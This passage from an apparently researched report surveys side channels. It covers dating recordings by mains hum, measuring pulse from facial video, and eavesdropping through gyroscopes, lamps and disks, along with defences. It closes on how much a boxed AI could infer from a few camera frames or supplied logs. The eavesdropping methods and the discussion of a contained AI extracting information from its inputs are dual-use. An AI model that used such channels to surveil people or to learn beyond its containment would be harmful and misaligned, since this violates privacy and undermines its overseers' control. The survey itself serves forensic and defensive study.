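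## Time, place and pulse from ordinary recordings

InjectEave needs a transmitter and a carefully chosen frequency to eavesdrop on headphones, but ordinary recordings can contain two other hidden signals. One is the frequency of the mains electricity, which can show when someone made a recording and on which power grid. The other is a person's pulse, which slightly changes the colour of the skin. Both signals are slow and regular, so an observer can recover very weak traces of them by averaging over seconds or minutes.

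### How the grid marks a recording

Mains electricity alternates at about 50 Hz in much of the world and 60 Hz in the Americas. The generators on a grid turn in step, slowing slightly when demand exceeds supply and speeding up when supply exceeds demand. The resulting changes in frequency are often only a few thousandths of a hertz, according to the 2012 BBC report *The hum that helps to fight crime*, and they are nearly identical at every socket on the grid. Operators keep correcting the frequency towards its nominal value, but the way it varies over several minutes is effectively random.

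A recorder that is plugged in, or close to a cable, picks up the mains electrically as a faint hum. Mains equipment also hums audibly, and *Detecting Malicious False Frame Injection Attacks on Surveillance Systems at the Edge* identifies this sound as the source of the signal in battery-powered devices. Of the hum's harmonics, the one at twice the mains frequency is often the easiest to measure.

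### Matching the hum to a log

To date a recording, an examiner first filters out everything except a narrow band around the hum. If noise is spread evenly up to 200 Hz, a band 2 Hz wide keeps only 1% of it, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 20 dB.

Software then cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces and finds the peak in the spectrum of each. A 16-second piece gives a spectrum with steps of 1/16 Hz, or 62.5 millihertz (mHz), which is much too coarse to follow changes of a few millihertz. Wyton and Rehman (2026), in *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, get a finer estimate by fitting a parabola through the highest point and its two neighbours:

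δ = ½ × (α − γ)/(α − 2β + γ),

where β is the height of the peak, α and γ are the heights of the points below and above it, and δ is the distance from the highest point to the true peak, in steps. Suppose the highest point is at 100 Hz and the three heights are 6, 10 and 7. Then δ is 0.071 of a step, or 4.5 mHz. The harmonic is at 100.0045 Hz, and the grid is at half that, 50.0022 Hz.

The last step is to slide the series of readings along a log of the grid's frequency and calculate the correlation at each position k:

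r(k) = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²),

where x stands for the readings from the recording, y for the same number of log readings starting at position k, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages. A perfect match scores 1.

For example, suppose a recording gives five readings, ten seconds apart, of 3, 6, 4, −2 and −6 mHz relative to 50 Hz. The log for that period has seven readings, 4, 1, 3, 3, −4, −8 and −5, so the recording could fit in three places.

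| Start in the log | Log readings (mHz) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 4, 1, 3, 3, −4 | 0.65 |
| Second reading | 1, 3, 3, −4, −8 | 0.99 |
| Third reading | 3, 3, −4, −8, −5 | 0.70 |

The recording fits the log best at the second reading, although its values are on average 2 mHz too high. A recorder whose clock runs 0.004% slow would cause this error, and subtracting the averages removes it. The other two positions also score fairly well, because the frequency changes slowly and neighbouring stretches of the log are similar. A recording with only five readings would have many false matches in a long log.

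### How long the recording has to be

In *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how often such matches go wrong. They cut clips from their own log of the Central China grid, added noise, and counted a match as correct if it fell within ten seconds of the true time. The table gives their results at a signal-to-noise ratio of −25 dB, where the hum had about 1/300 of the noise's power.

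| Length of clip | Length of log searched | Correct matches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 70 |
| 30 seconds | 50 minutes | 20 |
| 1 minute | 1 hour | 50 |
| 5 minutes | Up to about three weeks | About 90 |
| 8 minutes or more | 1,000 times the clip's length | 100 |

At −30 dB, no tested clip length worked reliably. Short clips fail because similar stretches recur in the log. Even without noise, a ten-minute clip correlated at 0.9 or better with about 200 positions in a week's log, though some of these must have been the correct position shifted by a few seconds. Hua and colleagues recommend recording for more than five minutes, or narrowing the search if the clip is shorter.

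These figures are optimistic for real recordings, because each clip came from the log itself and had never passed through a microphone. Wyton and Rehman found a usable trace of the mains in only 38% of the real audio recordings in a public collection. For those, searching a 24-hour log gave the time of recording to within about a second. They also tested whether the match could be used to distinguish true claimed times from false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 1 on the usable recordings but 0.774 on all 40 in the test. The main risk for examiners is therefore that a recording contains too little hum for them to date it.

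### Use by the police

The Metropolitan Police in London have logged the hum continuously since about 2005. Schneier's *Dating Recordings by Power Line Fluctuations* quotes a description of the log as having a reading every 1.5 seconds. The police laboratory has automated the matching and used it on evidence, according to *The Electric Network Frequency (ENF) as an Aid*.

The Register's *Met lab claims 'biggest breakthrough since Watergate'* (2010) describes a murder trial in which the hum helped prosecutors show that a seized voice recording was authentic, after the defence had suggested that a witness might have concocted it. In the firearms case that the BBC reported two years later, undercover officers had recorded an arms deal, and the defence claimed that the police had edited several recordings together. Such editing would leave a gap or two different patterns in the hum. Alan Cooper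 of the Metropolitan Police found that the hum matched the log at the stated dates and times. The court convicted three men and sentenced them to a total of 33 years.

Neither news report gives an error rate. In the firearms case, Cooper was checking a date the police had supplied, which is much easier than searching years of readings for an unknown date. He also used other kinds of analysis.

### Finding the grid

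A match also identifies the grid, since another grid's log would show a different pattern. Britain has a single grid, so recordings from Aberdeen and Southampton match the same log, and the match does not identify the town.

An observer without a log can still narrow down where a recording was made. A hum near 60 Hz rules out Europe, and grids also differ in how far and how quickly their frequency changes. *InterGridNet* (Korgialas, Tsingalis and colleagues, 2025) describes neural networks trained to recognise nine grids from these differences. The software first sorts a recording as 50 Hz or 60 Hz, then classifies it in 16-second pieces. It accepts an answer only if at least three quarters of the pieces give the same result. On 100 ten-minute samples, including ten from grids outside the nine, it was right 92% of the time.

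That figure overstates how well the method works on ordinary recordings, because 60 of the samples came straight from a power socket and the other 40 from a microphone beside large electrical equipment. In a smaller practice set, the software identified 97% of the socket recordings but only 80% of the microphone recordings. It can also name only the nine grids it was trained on, so the best possible output for a recording from any other grid is "none of these".

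Finding a position within one grid is harder still. When a generator fails, the disturbance spreads at about 500 miles a second, so it reaches a socket 250 miles away half a second later. *Feasibility Study on Intra-Grid Location Estimation Using Power ENF Signals* (2021) found such small differences between simultaneous recordings from different places on the same American grids. According to *On Spectrogram Analysis in a Multiple Classifier Fusion Framework* (2024), the fast variations become less alike with distance, so an observer with several reference points might be able to estimate a location. But the 2021 study used clean signals from sockets, and the noise in an ordinary recording could easily hide these differences.

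### Lamp flicker at 30 frames a second

A lamp on the mains flickers at twice the mains frequency, because the current peaks once in each direction during every cycle. At 30 frames a second, video has a Nyquist limit of 15 Hz, far below a flicker of 100 or 120 Hz. The flicker survives as an alias. *Detecting the Presence of ENF Signal in Digital Videos* (2019) gives the example of a 100 Hz flicker filmed at 29.97 frames a second, a common video rate, which appears at

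|100 − 3 × 29.97| = 10.09 Hz.

The alias keeps the pattern needed to date the video. If the grid's frequency rises by 0.01 Hz, the flicker rises by 0.02 Hz and the alias moves from 10.09 to 10.11 Hz. An examiner can average the still parts of each frame into one brightness reading and follow the alias through the video. The ideal scene is a blank white wall, according to *"Seeing" Electric Network Frequency from Events* (2023), because anything that moves also changes the brightness.

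This approach fails when the flicker frequency is an exact multiple of the frame rate. Every frame then captures the lamp at the same point in its cycle, so the flicker aliases to 0 Hz and looks like constant light. This happens when 120 Hz flicker is recorded at exactly 30 frames a second, a common rate in countries with 60 Hz mains, or when 100 Hz flicker is recorded at exactly 25, a common rate in countries with 50 Hz mains.

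A rolling shutter gets round this by sampling the light row by row, thousands of times a second. The flicker appears as light and dark bands across the picture. However, the camera records no rows during the gap between frames. Vatansever, Dirik and Memon (2019), in *Analysis of Rolling Shutter Effect on ENF based Video Forensics*, calculated the effect of joining the rows as if there were no gap. For a 100 Hz flicker filmed at 30 frames a second, the strongest trace moves to 70 Hz once the gap takes up about 15% of each frame period, to 40 Hz at about 45%, and to 10 Hz at about 75%. The trace also weakens as the gap grows.

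Wyton and Rehman avoid the shift by placing each row at the moment the camera exposed it and filling the gaps with zeros. They also subtract each row's average over the whole video to remove the still scene. On videos filmed under suitable conditions, the frequency they recovered had an average correlation of 0.98 with a simultaneous recording of the mains. The method would fail on a 50 Hz grid if the exposure were exactly a hundredth of a second, because each row would collect light over one full cycle of the flicker.

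A short clip can't reliably show whether it was filmed on a 50 Hz or 60 Hz grid. Automatic exposure and video compression make whole frames slightly brighter or darker, which leaves traces at every multiple of the frame rate. The fourth multiple is 100 Hz at 25 frames a second and 120 Hz at 30, the same rates at which lights flicker on 50 Hz and 60 Hz grids. In *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (Wyton and Rehman, 2026), all 346 clips filmed or generated at common frame rates gave the answer expected from their frame rate. A longer recording helps if there is a log of the grid's frequency to compare it with, because the false signal follows the camera's clock while the real flicker follows the grid.

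### Forged hum and missing logs

Wyton and Rehman found that AI-generated clips contained a spectral line near 100 or 120 Hz about as strong as the one in real footage. They had expected generated video to lack mains flicker, which would have made it easy to detect, but the line's strength separated generated from real video no better than guessing. They concluded that only a match with an independent log is good evidence that a recording is genuine.

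One test compared a real scene recorded on a 50 Hz grid with two AI recreations of it, which flickered at a harmonic of 60 Hz instead. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same researchers found that clips at 24 or 30 frames a second tend to give a 60 Hz reading whatever the grid frequency.

A match with a log can also be forged. Someone with access to the log could remove the original hum from a recording and add one that fits a false date. Wyton and Rehman do not test against a forger who splices in genuine hum from the right grid and time. The hum also doesn't protect against edits to the picture alone, because swapping a face in a real video leaves the flicker of a background lamp unchanged.

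Logs of mains frequency are public for Britain and continental Europe, restricted in the United States and unpublished in China. Anyone can start a log by recording from a socket, but it can't date recordings made before it began. A boxed AI would need its keepers to supply a log covering the right period. Without one, it could still compare the flicker in a video with the hum in its soundtrack. Wyton and Rehman found a correlation of 0.80 between the two in one genuine recording. This comparison can't date the video, but a clear mismatch would suggest that the sound and picture came from different times.

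### Pulse from the colour of skin

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the skin, and because blood absorbs green light strongly, the skin then reflects slightly less green. The eye can't see the change, but an ordinary camera records it. Measuring the pulse this way is called remote photoplethysmography. *Mobile Imaging Solutions for Medical Diagnosis* (2026) credits Verkruysse and colleagues with introducing the idea in 2008, using video of faces.

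In the simplest version, software finds the face in each frame and averages the green values of its skin pixels. It then filters the resulting series to keep only plausible heart rates, say 0.7 to 3 Hz, or 42 to 180 beats a minute. The highest peak in the remaining spectrum gives the pulse, so a peak at 1.2 Hz means 72 beats a minute. Even 30 frames a second is fast enough, because the Nyquist limit at that rate is 15 Hz, five times the fastest pulse in this range.

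Many systems use all three colour channels, because a passing shadow dims red, green and blue together while blood affects them unequally. Independent component analysis searches for the mixtures of the three channels that vary most independently of one another, and one of these often follows the pulse.

Another method does not need visible skin. The head moves slightly each time the heart pumps blood, and software can track that movement. The 2026 review gives the method's error as 2.2% compared with an electrocardiogram (ECG), which would be about 1.5 beats a minute at a heart rate of 70.

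### What averaging over time gains

Suppose that, after averaging over the skin, each frame's brightness still contains five times as much noise as pulse. For a steady rhythm in random noise, the power of the rhythm relative to the noise at the same frequency is about

N × A²/(4σ²),

where N is the number of frames, A the size of the rhythm either way, and σ the noise in each frame. A minute of video at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames, which gives 1,800/(4 × 25), or 18. The pulse stands out clearly. Ten seconds of video gives a ratio of only 3, and a random peak elsewhere in the range could easily be as high.

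An observer can't combine a minute of speech in this way, because a recogniser has to work with slices of about 25 milliseconds. A minute is 2,400 times as long, so with the same noise an observer can find a steady rhythm about 34 dB weaker than a sound lasting one slice. A pulse also requires only one number a minute, whereas a transcript requires several new sounds every second.

The gain eventually levels off because a heart doesn't beat at a constant rate. Over several minutes, the pulse speeds up and slows down, which spreads out its peak in the spectrum. Mains frequency changes too, but the log records the pattern of those changes. Each reading averages several seconds of hum, and the match combines hundreds of readings by comparing their pattern with the one in the log.

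### Making the pulse visible

In 2012, Wu and colleagues introduced Eulerian video magnification, which exaggerates such changes so that people can see them. The software separates each frame into coarse and fine detail and filters the brightness at every point over time, keeping only a chosen range of frequencies. It multiplies what remains by a factor and adds the result back to the video. If the pulse changes the skin's brightness by a fifth of a step, a factor of 100 turns this into 20 steps, and the face visibly flushes with every beat.

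The same procedure magnifies small movements. If a pattern with brightness f(x) shifts by a small distance d, its brightness at x becomes approximately

f(x) + d × f′(x),

where f′ is the brightness gradient. Multiplying the second term by α and adding it back gives f(x) + (1 + α) × d × f′(x), which is roughly what the camera would have recorded if the pattern had moved 1 + α times as far. The approximation fails when the magnified movement is large compared with the detail in the picture.

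Magnification enlarges the noise in the chosen frequency range along with the pulse, so only the filtering improves the signal-to-noise ratio. A program that measures only the heart rate can skip the magnification and read the rate from the spectrum.

### Motion, compression and skin tone

Recent tests have mostly used favourable conditions. In *Facial video photoplethysmography for measuring average and quasi-instantaneous heart rate*, Pstras, Okupnik and colleagues (2025) filmed 35 healthy volunteers (median age 25) sitting in front of a phone on a tripod. They compared heart rates from the video with an ECG over a whole minute and over periods of ten and four seconds. The short periods are a much harder test because a simple spectrum covering four seconds has steps of 15 beats a minute, compared with one beat a minute for a spectrum covering 60 seconds.

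Movement is a more serious problem than random noise, because turning the head can change the light on a face far more than the pulse does. If someone nods or walks at a steady pace, the rhythm may fall within the range of heart rates, and a filter can't remove it. Compression codecs usually store colour in less detail than brightness, and their rounding can erase the pulse before any averaging begins. *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of a Real-Time Remote Photoplethysmography (rPPG) Acquisition System* (2025) reports lower accuracy on one collection of videos with head movement and another with heavy compression and uncontrolled lighting. Its live test involved one person at rest.

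The method also works less well on darker skin, where melanin absorbs more of the light before it can return from the blood vessels. *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* calls this a severe limitation, and its webcam experiment included only white participants for that reason. After poor videos and careless answers were removed, 94 of 149 people remained. It is hard to establish from existing data how much skin tone affects accuracy. *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets* tried to chart the skin tones in public datasets, but some gave only labels such as "White" or "Asian", and others gave no information.

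Long recordings in realistic conditions are also scarce, so for *Evaluating remote photoplethysmography*, Rodrigues and Garcia (2025) filmed 26 people for ten minutes each with a cheap webcam in uncontrolled light. The participants were mostly young students, and none had skin in the two darkest of the six standard categories. The evidence is therefore strongest for the average pulse of a young, light-skinned person who sits still in good light.

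A pulse is also uncertain evidence that a face is real. Wyton and Rehman's system looks for a pulse by comparing the video with a copy whose frames have been shuffled. Shuffling destroys any rhythm but keeps the brightness values, so a real pulse should produce a higher peak in the original. They treat a missing pulse as uninformative, because compression often removes the pulse from genuine video. Their full system combined this test with several others, but it was right only about half the time on unfamiliar, compressed videos that included face swaps.

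## What the cases have in common and what limits them

A song played near a hard disk and a heartbeat filmed on a face involve different physics, but observers recover them in much the same way. The hidden signal slightly changes the output of a sensor not built to record it, and an observer who knows what to look for separates that change from the rest of the data. The next table compares the main cases.

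| Case | Physical path and sensor | Samples per second | Task and best result | Distance | Loudness | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues | Sound moves a chip bag; high-speed camera | 2,200 | Speech, intelligibility 0.77 | 0.5–2 m | 80–110 dB | Nothing about the speaker |
| Long and colleagues | Sound in a table shakes a phone's lens; rolling shutter | Over 32,000 rows | Ten digits, 80.7% right | Same table | 85 dB | Recordings of the same speakers |
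| Michalevsky and colleagues | Sound in a table shakes a phone; gyroscope | 200 | Eleven words, 65% right | Same table | 75 dB | Recordings of the one speaker |
| *Your Camera Can Hear You* | A phone's loudspeaker shakes its case; gyroscope | 800–1,000 | Free speech, 52.1% word accuracy | Same phone | Full volume | The language and the general physics of phones |
| *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips* | Sound shakes a membrane; optical mouse | 8,000 | Ten digits, 61.6% right | On the membrane | 80 dB | Recordings from the same set-up |
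| Kwong and colleagues | Sound pushes a disk's head; position error signal | Roughly 24,000 | One song, identified | Near the drive | 90 dB | A catalogue containing the song |
| Nassi and colleagues (desk lamp) | Sound moves a bulb; photodiode | 2,000 | Speech, intelligibility 0.45 | 35 m | 75 dB | A view of the bulb |
| Nassi and colleagues (card reader) | Power use changes a light; security camera | Tens of thousands of rows | A 256-bit key | 16 m | No sound | A flaw in the card's software |
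| Basak and colleagues | An earpiece shakes a phone; radar | 4,000 | Free speech, 44.7% word accuracy | 0.25–1.25 m | A phone call | Radar recordings for training |
| Yan and colleagues | Audio mixes with a radio carrier; radio receiver | Not the limit | Speech, 93.7% word accuracy | 0.5 m | No sound in the room | The headphone model and its best frequency |
| Wyton and Rehman | Mains hum; microphone | Ordinary audio | Time of recording, to about a second | Same grid | Faint hum | A log of the grid |
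| Pulse from video | Blood changes the skin's colour; camera | 30 | Average heart rate | Face in view | No sound | The range of likely heart rates |

These results can't be ranked because the tasks differ so much. Guessing gets 10% of digits right but almost no words of free speech, so a word accuracy of 52.1% is a greater achievement than a digit accuracy of 61.6%. The distances can also mislead, since the telescope stood 35 metres from the desk lamp but the loudspeaker was only 25 centimetres from the bulb.

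### Four conditions

All of these methods depend on four conditions. The signal has to reach the sensor, stand out from the noise after averaging, and survive sampling and processing. The observer then has to tell it apart from signals with other causes.

For speech, the most common obstacle is getting enough vibration into the sensor, which is why phones picked up loudspeakers but not people talking nearby. *Your Camera Can Hear You* also lists earphones and background noise as sources that put too little energy into a phone's case.

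Noise and aliasing cause different mistakes, as the same phone recordings show. At full volume, the recogniser replaced 41.4% of the words with wrong ones but left out only 3.9%. The vibrations were well above the noise, but aliasing made some speech sounds resemble others. At 60% of maximum volume, the recogniser left out 26.3% of the words because the weaker syllables were lost in the noise.

Doing very well on one condition doesn't make up for failing another. Phone cameras, for example, read more than 32,000 rows a second, but the table and lens transmitted little of the signal above 600 Hz.

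Controls help rule out other causes. Davis and colleagues filmed a brick, for example, and Nassi and colleagues sounded an air horn beside a lamp. Researchers can also separate sources by frequency or position. In a demonstration on the InjectEave project page, the team retuned its carrier to switch from one brand of headphones to another nearby, then turned the antennas to pick out one of two identical pairs.

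### How much information a sensor can carry

Claude Shannon's theory of communication, published in the late 1940s, sets an upper limit on how much information can pass through a noisy channel. For random noise spread evenly over the channel's frequencies, the limit is

C = B × log₂(1 + SNR),

where C is the capacity in bits a second and B the bandwidth in hertz. SNR here is a ratio of powers, so 20 dB counts as 100. A sensor's bandwidth is at most its Nyquist limit, which is 500 Hz for a sensor read 1,000 times a second. At 20 dB, its capacity is 500 × log₂(101), or about 3,300 bits a second.

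| Signal-to-noise ratio | Capacity at 200 readings a second | Capacity at 1,000 readings a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 670 bits/s | 3,300 bits/s |
| 0 dB | 100 bits/s | 500 bits/s |
| −10 dB | 14 bits/s | 69 bits/s |

Speech carries information at a far lower rate than most of these figures. For *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues recorded 170 people reading short texts in 17 languages. They used written text to estimate how hard each syllable is to predict from the one before it in the same word, then multiplied the result by the speed of speech. The average was 39 bits a second, with a standard deviation of 5. A syllable that carries five bits is like a choice among 32 possibilities, and one that carries eight is like a choice among 256, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*.

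The estimate leaves out long pauses, tone of voice and the speaker's identity. It also doesn't account for what a listener can predict from grammar and the topic, and doing so would lower the figure. It is still precise enough for this comparison. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, a sensor read 200 times a second has about 17 times the capacity needed for the words. In theory, it would have just enough at −5 dB, when the noise is about three times as powerful as the signal.

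*Your Camera Can Hear You* calculates the capacity from a real recording of one sentence on one phone. The capacity was 1,370 bits a second at about 1,000 readings a second and 354 bits a second at 200 readings a second, both well above 39 bits a second.

Many tasks need much less information than a conversation does. Choosing among ten equally likely digits takes 3.3 bits, and telling a man from a woman takes one. Finding the right second in a 24-hour log of the mains takes about 16. In the smart-card demonstration, Nassi and colleagues recovered 256 bits in 65 minutes, about one bit every 15 seconds. A channel that carries far too little information for conversation can therefore leak a secret key, as long as the key stays the same while the attacker collects measurements.

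A sensor's capacity to carry sound depends on more than how much data it produces. Bits that record only noise carry no information about speech, and a high-speed video of a brick has an enormous data rate but contains almost none of the sound in the room. *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips* compares side channels by multiplying their sampling rates by the number of bits in each sample, which gives 3,200 bits a second for the 2014 gyroscope, 14,600 for the mouse and 28,800 for LidarPhone, which used the laser rangefinder of a robot vacuum cleaner. The researchers link higher rates to better results, and LidarPhone's accuracy of 91% exceeds the mouse's 61%. But the experiments differed in almost every other respect, so the higher rate may not explain the difference.

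### Why speech fails at 200 readings a second

The phone recogniser's word accuracy was only 2.3% with a gyroscope sampled at 200 Hz, even though the gyroscope appears to have more than enough capacity at that rate. This happens because Shannon's limit applies to a signal designed for the channel, and speech isn't designed for a gyroscope.

A sender who controlled the sound could do much better. A phone could play 16 tones, 5 Hz apart, and switch each one on or off every fifth of a second. That would send 80 bits a second, about twice the rate at which speech conveys information. The tones could lie between 215 and 290 Hz, which a small loudspeaker can play. A sensor sampling 200 times a second would record them between 15 and 90 Hz without overlap, so the receiver could read them all.

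A voice carries information across several thousand hertz, and when a sensor takes only 200 readings a second, aliasing makes much of that information overlap. A capacity calculated from signal strength doesn't reflect this loss, because the overlapping frequencies count as signal even when nobody can separate them.

The score of 2.3% measures the performance of one kind of recogniser, so it doesn't rule out other traces of the words in the samples. Changes in loudness survive, for instance. A better recogniser might extract more, but it would have to rely increasingly on knowledge of what people tend to say.

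### What prior knowledge adds

An observer combines what the sensor measured with what was likely in the first place. In terms of probability,

P(words | signal) ∝ P(signal | words) × P(words).

The first factor on the right measures how well the words explain the signal, and the second measures how likely the words were before the signal was recorded. The first factor usually determines the answer when the signal is strong, but many sentences explain a weak signal about equally well, so the answer then depends on the second factor.

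Suppose someone says "Bergen" in a sentence where "Berlin" would be 20 times as likely. If the measurement favours "Bergen" by four to one, the combined odds still favour "Berlin" by five to one, so the observer's best guess is wrong. This error is most likely with surprising names and facts, which are often what an eavesdropper most wants to know.

Context helped the phone recogniser in *Your Camera Can Hear You*, whose word accuracy rose from 42.4% for sentences of fewer than ten words to 55.1% for those of 40 or more. The researchers then gave each transcript to GPT-5.4, without the sensor data, and told it to produce a coherent sentence. This raised average word accuracy from 52.1% to 60.1%.

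The model corrected 27% of the incorrect nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but spoiled a few that had been right. Letter-by-letter accuracy fell slightly, from 74.3% to 73.0%, because rewriting a whole word can change letters that were right.

The errors also became harder to notice. One raw transcript read "she had not been able to get away this sendement", where the speaker had said "this morning". A reader can see that "sendement" is a mistake, but would have no reason to doubt a correction to "this evening". Context helps even less with numbers. One test sentence on the InjectEave project page contains the bank PIN 9-5-2-7, which a language model could not predict from the rest of the sentence.

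Models that produce sound carry the same risk. InjectEave cleans up its recordings with a generative model trained on clean speech. The model alters a noisy recording step by step to make it more like the training examples. If the input is only noise, the output may be fluent speech that nobody said, so a clean-sounding result is poor evidence that the words are right.

### Telling recovery from guessing

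Three tests help to separate recovery from guessing: speakers the system has never heard, an open vocabulary, and recordings that contain only noise.

Tests should use speakers who are not in the training data, because otherwise a system can succeed by matching a recording to another of the same voice. The sentences and devices should be new as well. *Your Camera Can Hear You* met these requirements. Long and colleagues did not test on new speakers, so their digit scores may not hold for other people.

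An open-vocabulary system has to produce the words itself. A classifier limited to ten digits will label even a cough as a digit, and would get one spoken digit in ten right by guessing. Free speech has so many possible sentences that even modest word accuracy is hard to reach by chance.

In a noise-only test, the experimenter records the sensor in silence and processes the recording as usual, so any words in the output must come from the model. The quietest *Side Eye* recordings were close to such a test, and the classifier still scored 16% on digits. A related check scores each transcript against the wrong sentence. Any remaining score comes from common words such as "the", not from the measurement.

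*Your Camera Can Hear You* reports no test on silent recordings, but its result at 200 readings a second partly makes up for this. The researchers trained the networks for that rate on the same audiobooks, so the networks had the same opportunity to learn English, but their word accuracy was only 2.3%. Knowledge of the language alone evidently helped very little, so nearly all of the 52.1% accuracy at the higher rate must have come from the vibrations.

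This argument doesn't cover the eight points that GPT-5.4 added. The test sentences came from public-domain books, which may have been in the model's training data, so it may have memorized some of them. Unpublished sentences would give a fairer test.

Listening tests need similar care. The InjectEave project page prints each sentence beside its recovered audio, so visitors who read the text first will probably overestimate how intelligible the audio is.

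### How realistic the tests are

Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to assume conditions that suit an attack, which can make the attack seem more practical than it is. They rated published attacks on sensors by range, by the cost and size of the equipment, and by what the attacker must know. Eavesdropping through motion sensors rated well on cost because it needs no extra equipment, but its range was a metre or less. Many of the radio attacks worked only within ten centimetres, and some required equipment costing more than $10,000.

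Nearly all the speech experiments used loudspeakers, often played much louder than conversation. Many placed the sensor within a metre of the loudspeaker, on a surface that vibrated easily.

Researchers often knew the target device as well. *Your Camera Can Hear You* cites earlier work on side channels in which testing on the same device used for training exaggerated accuracy by up to a factor of ten. The phone study avoided this problem and used a realistic source of sound, since people often play calls through a phone's loudspeaker. The study is therefore better evidence of a practical threat than the mouse experiments, in which a thin membrane replaced the desk.

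Most of the confirmed uses outside laboratories are old or official. Soviet intelligence listened to embassies with the Buran system and with a device hidden in a gift to the American ambassador, both built by its engineers for that purpose. British police have used mains hum as evidence in court. None of the studies described here documents a criminal or an intelligence service using an ordinary camera, mouse, hard disk or motion sensor to recover speech. The InjectEave recordings in hotel and meeting rooms were the researchers' own demonstrations.

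This lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody uses the methods, because a program that reads a gyroscope leaves few traces and a spy has no reason to publish. Such use is probably rare, though, since someone who can install software or enter the room can often use a real microphone. Side channels matter most where microphones are absent, switched off or closely guarded.

### Comparing defences

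A defence has to remove at least one of the four conditions. The next table compares the main options, using results from the experiments where available.

| Defence | Condition it breaks | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | Surviving sampling | Phone word accuracy fell from 52.1% to 2.3% | A few expected words may still leak |
| Coarser readings | Standing out from noise | Halving a mouse's resolution cost six points on digits | Averaging recovers some of the detail |
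| Rubber mat under a phone | Reaching the sensor | Digits recognised from video fell from 79.7% to 65.4% | Much of the vibration still gets through |
| Locked camera lens | Reaching the sensor | Digits recognised from video fell from 79.7% to 16.7% | The gyroscope still responds |
| Twisted cable | Reaching the receiver | The leak from a loudspeaker cable fell by 10.7 dB | A stronger transmitter can make up for it |
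| Removing the sensor or its data | Reaching the observer | That route closes completely | The device loses a function |

Lowering the sampling rate generally removes more information than making the readings coarser. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, doubling the noise amplitude lowers the ratio to 14 dB and the capacity by about 29%. Halving the sampling rate without changing the ratio lowers the capacity by 50%, and for speech it also increases aliasing.

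Browsers normally report mouse movements too slowly to capture speech, but *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips* found that opening the developer console in Chromium-based browsers temporarily raised the rate to 1,000 Hz. Limits on sensor rates need not inconvenience many apps. *Your Camera Can Hear You* cites earlier research that found that fewer than 4% of the apps that used the fastest motion readings on Android 10 declared the permission for high rates on Android 12.

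Xiao and colleagues rate an anti-aliasing filter as one of the easier defences to adopt, with low cost, little maintenance and little effect on normal use. They rate shielding as moderately demanding on all three counts. Both can interfere with the sensor's purpose. For example, a gyroscope that filters out fast vibrations may be worse at steadying a picture.

Xiao and colleagues also found few defences designed to keep a sensor's measurements confidential. Most work on sensor security aims to prevent false readings, and those defences don't always help against eavesdropping. For example, extra sensors can help a drone ignore one that someone has tampered with, but they also give an eavesdropper more recordings to combine. Encryption protects readings on their way to the computer, but not from a program that has permission to read them.

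Damping and shielding have to be in place before the sensor takes its readings. Before sharing a recording, someone can still round its values, filter it and lower its sampling rate, or delete one of its data streams.

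## How much could an AI infer from a few camera frames?

Most of the observers described so far knew what they were looking for, such as a voice, a pulse or the hum of a particular power grid. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a sufficiently capable mind could manage with far less to go on. In *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), part essay and part short story, he imagines a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he claims, it would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though as "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He suggests that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

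If he is right, showing a boxed AI a few pictures may reveal far more to it than a person would see in them. Critics have disputed the claim's physics, and others have set decoding puzzles to test the general idea.

### The story behind the claim

Stars around the galaxy start to flicker, one every second, and people on Earth record the flickers as bits. After about five hours, the sequence nearly repeats from the 16,385th bit, which suggests a grid with 16,384 bits in each row. When the flickering stops after a month and a half, the grid has 256 rows and about 4.2 million bits.

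After years of study, two theories remain. In one, the grid is a picture of objects in five dimensions. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, whose cells change step by step according to a fixed rule. Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and looks nothing like what the automaton theory predicted. A third grid shows how the movement changes, and after that there are few surprises.

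The senders are running humanity as a simulation, which puts humanity in the position of a boxed AI. They think so slowly that three of their days last half a billion years on Earth. In that time humanity talks its way onto their internet and starts building machines in their world. The story depends on time as well as intelligence, because a whole civilisation has ten years to study each grid.

### What three frames contain

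One frame gives the apple's position, two give its speed and three give its acceleration. Suppose a webcam takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers one millimetre. If the apple drops 20.0 millimetres between the first two frames and 30.9 between the next two, its acceleration is

a = (0.0309 − 0.0200)/(1/30)² = 9.8 m/s².

An error of half a millimetre in each position would make this figure uncertain by about 11%. An observer who didn't know the frame rate or the pixel size could say only that the apple's speed increases by 10.9 pixels per frame every frame.

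### Counting evidence in bits

Yudkowsky measures people and machines against an ideal reasoner that makes full use of its evidence. This reasoner uses Bayesian updating, the same rule used to weigh a faint recording against what people tend to say. The better a hypothesis predicted an observation, the more its probability rises relative to the others.

The reasoner also needs probabilities to start from. A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis H the weight

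P(H) ∝ 2^(−L),

where L is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces H's predictions. Each extra bit halves the weight. If theory A takes 100 bits and theory B takes 110, A starts with odds of 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to one. Now suppose B predicts every observation with certainty while A gives each one a probability of a half. Every observation doubles the odds on B, so the theories draw level after ten observations, and after 15 B leads by 32 to one. If both theories predict the same thing, the odds stay at 1,024 to one however long the reasoner watches.

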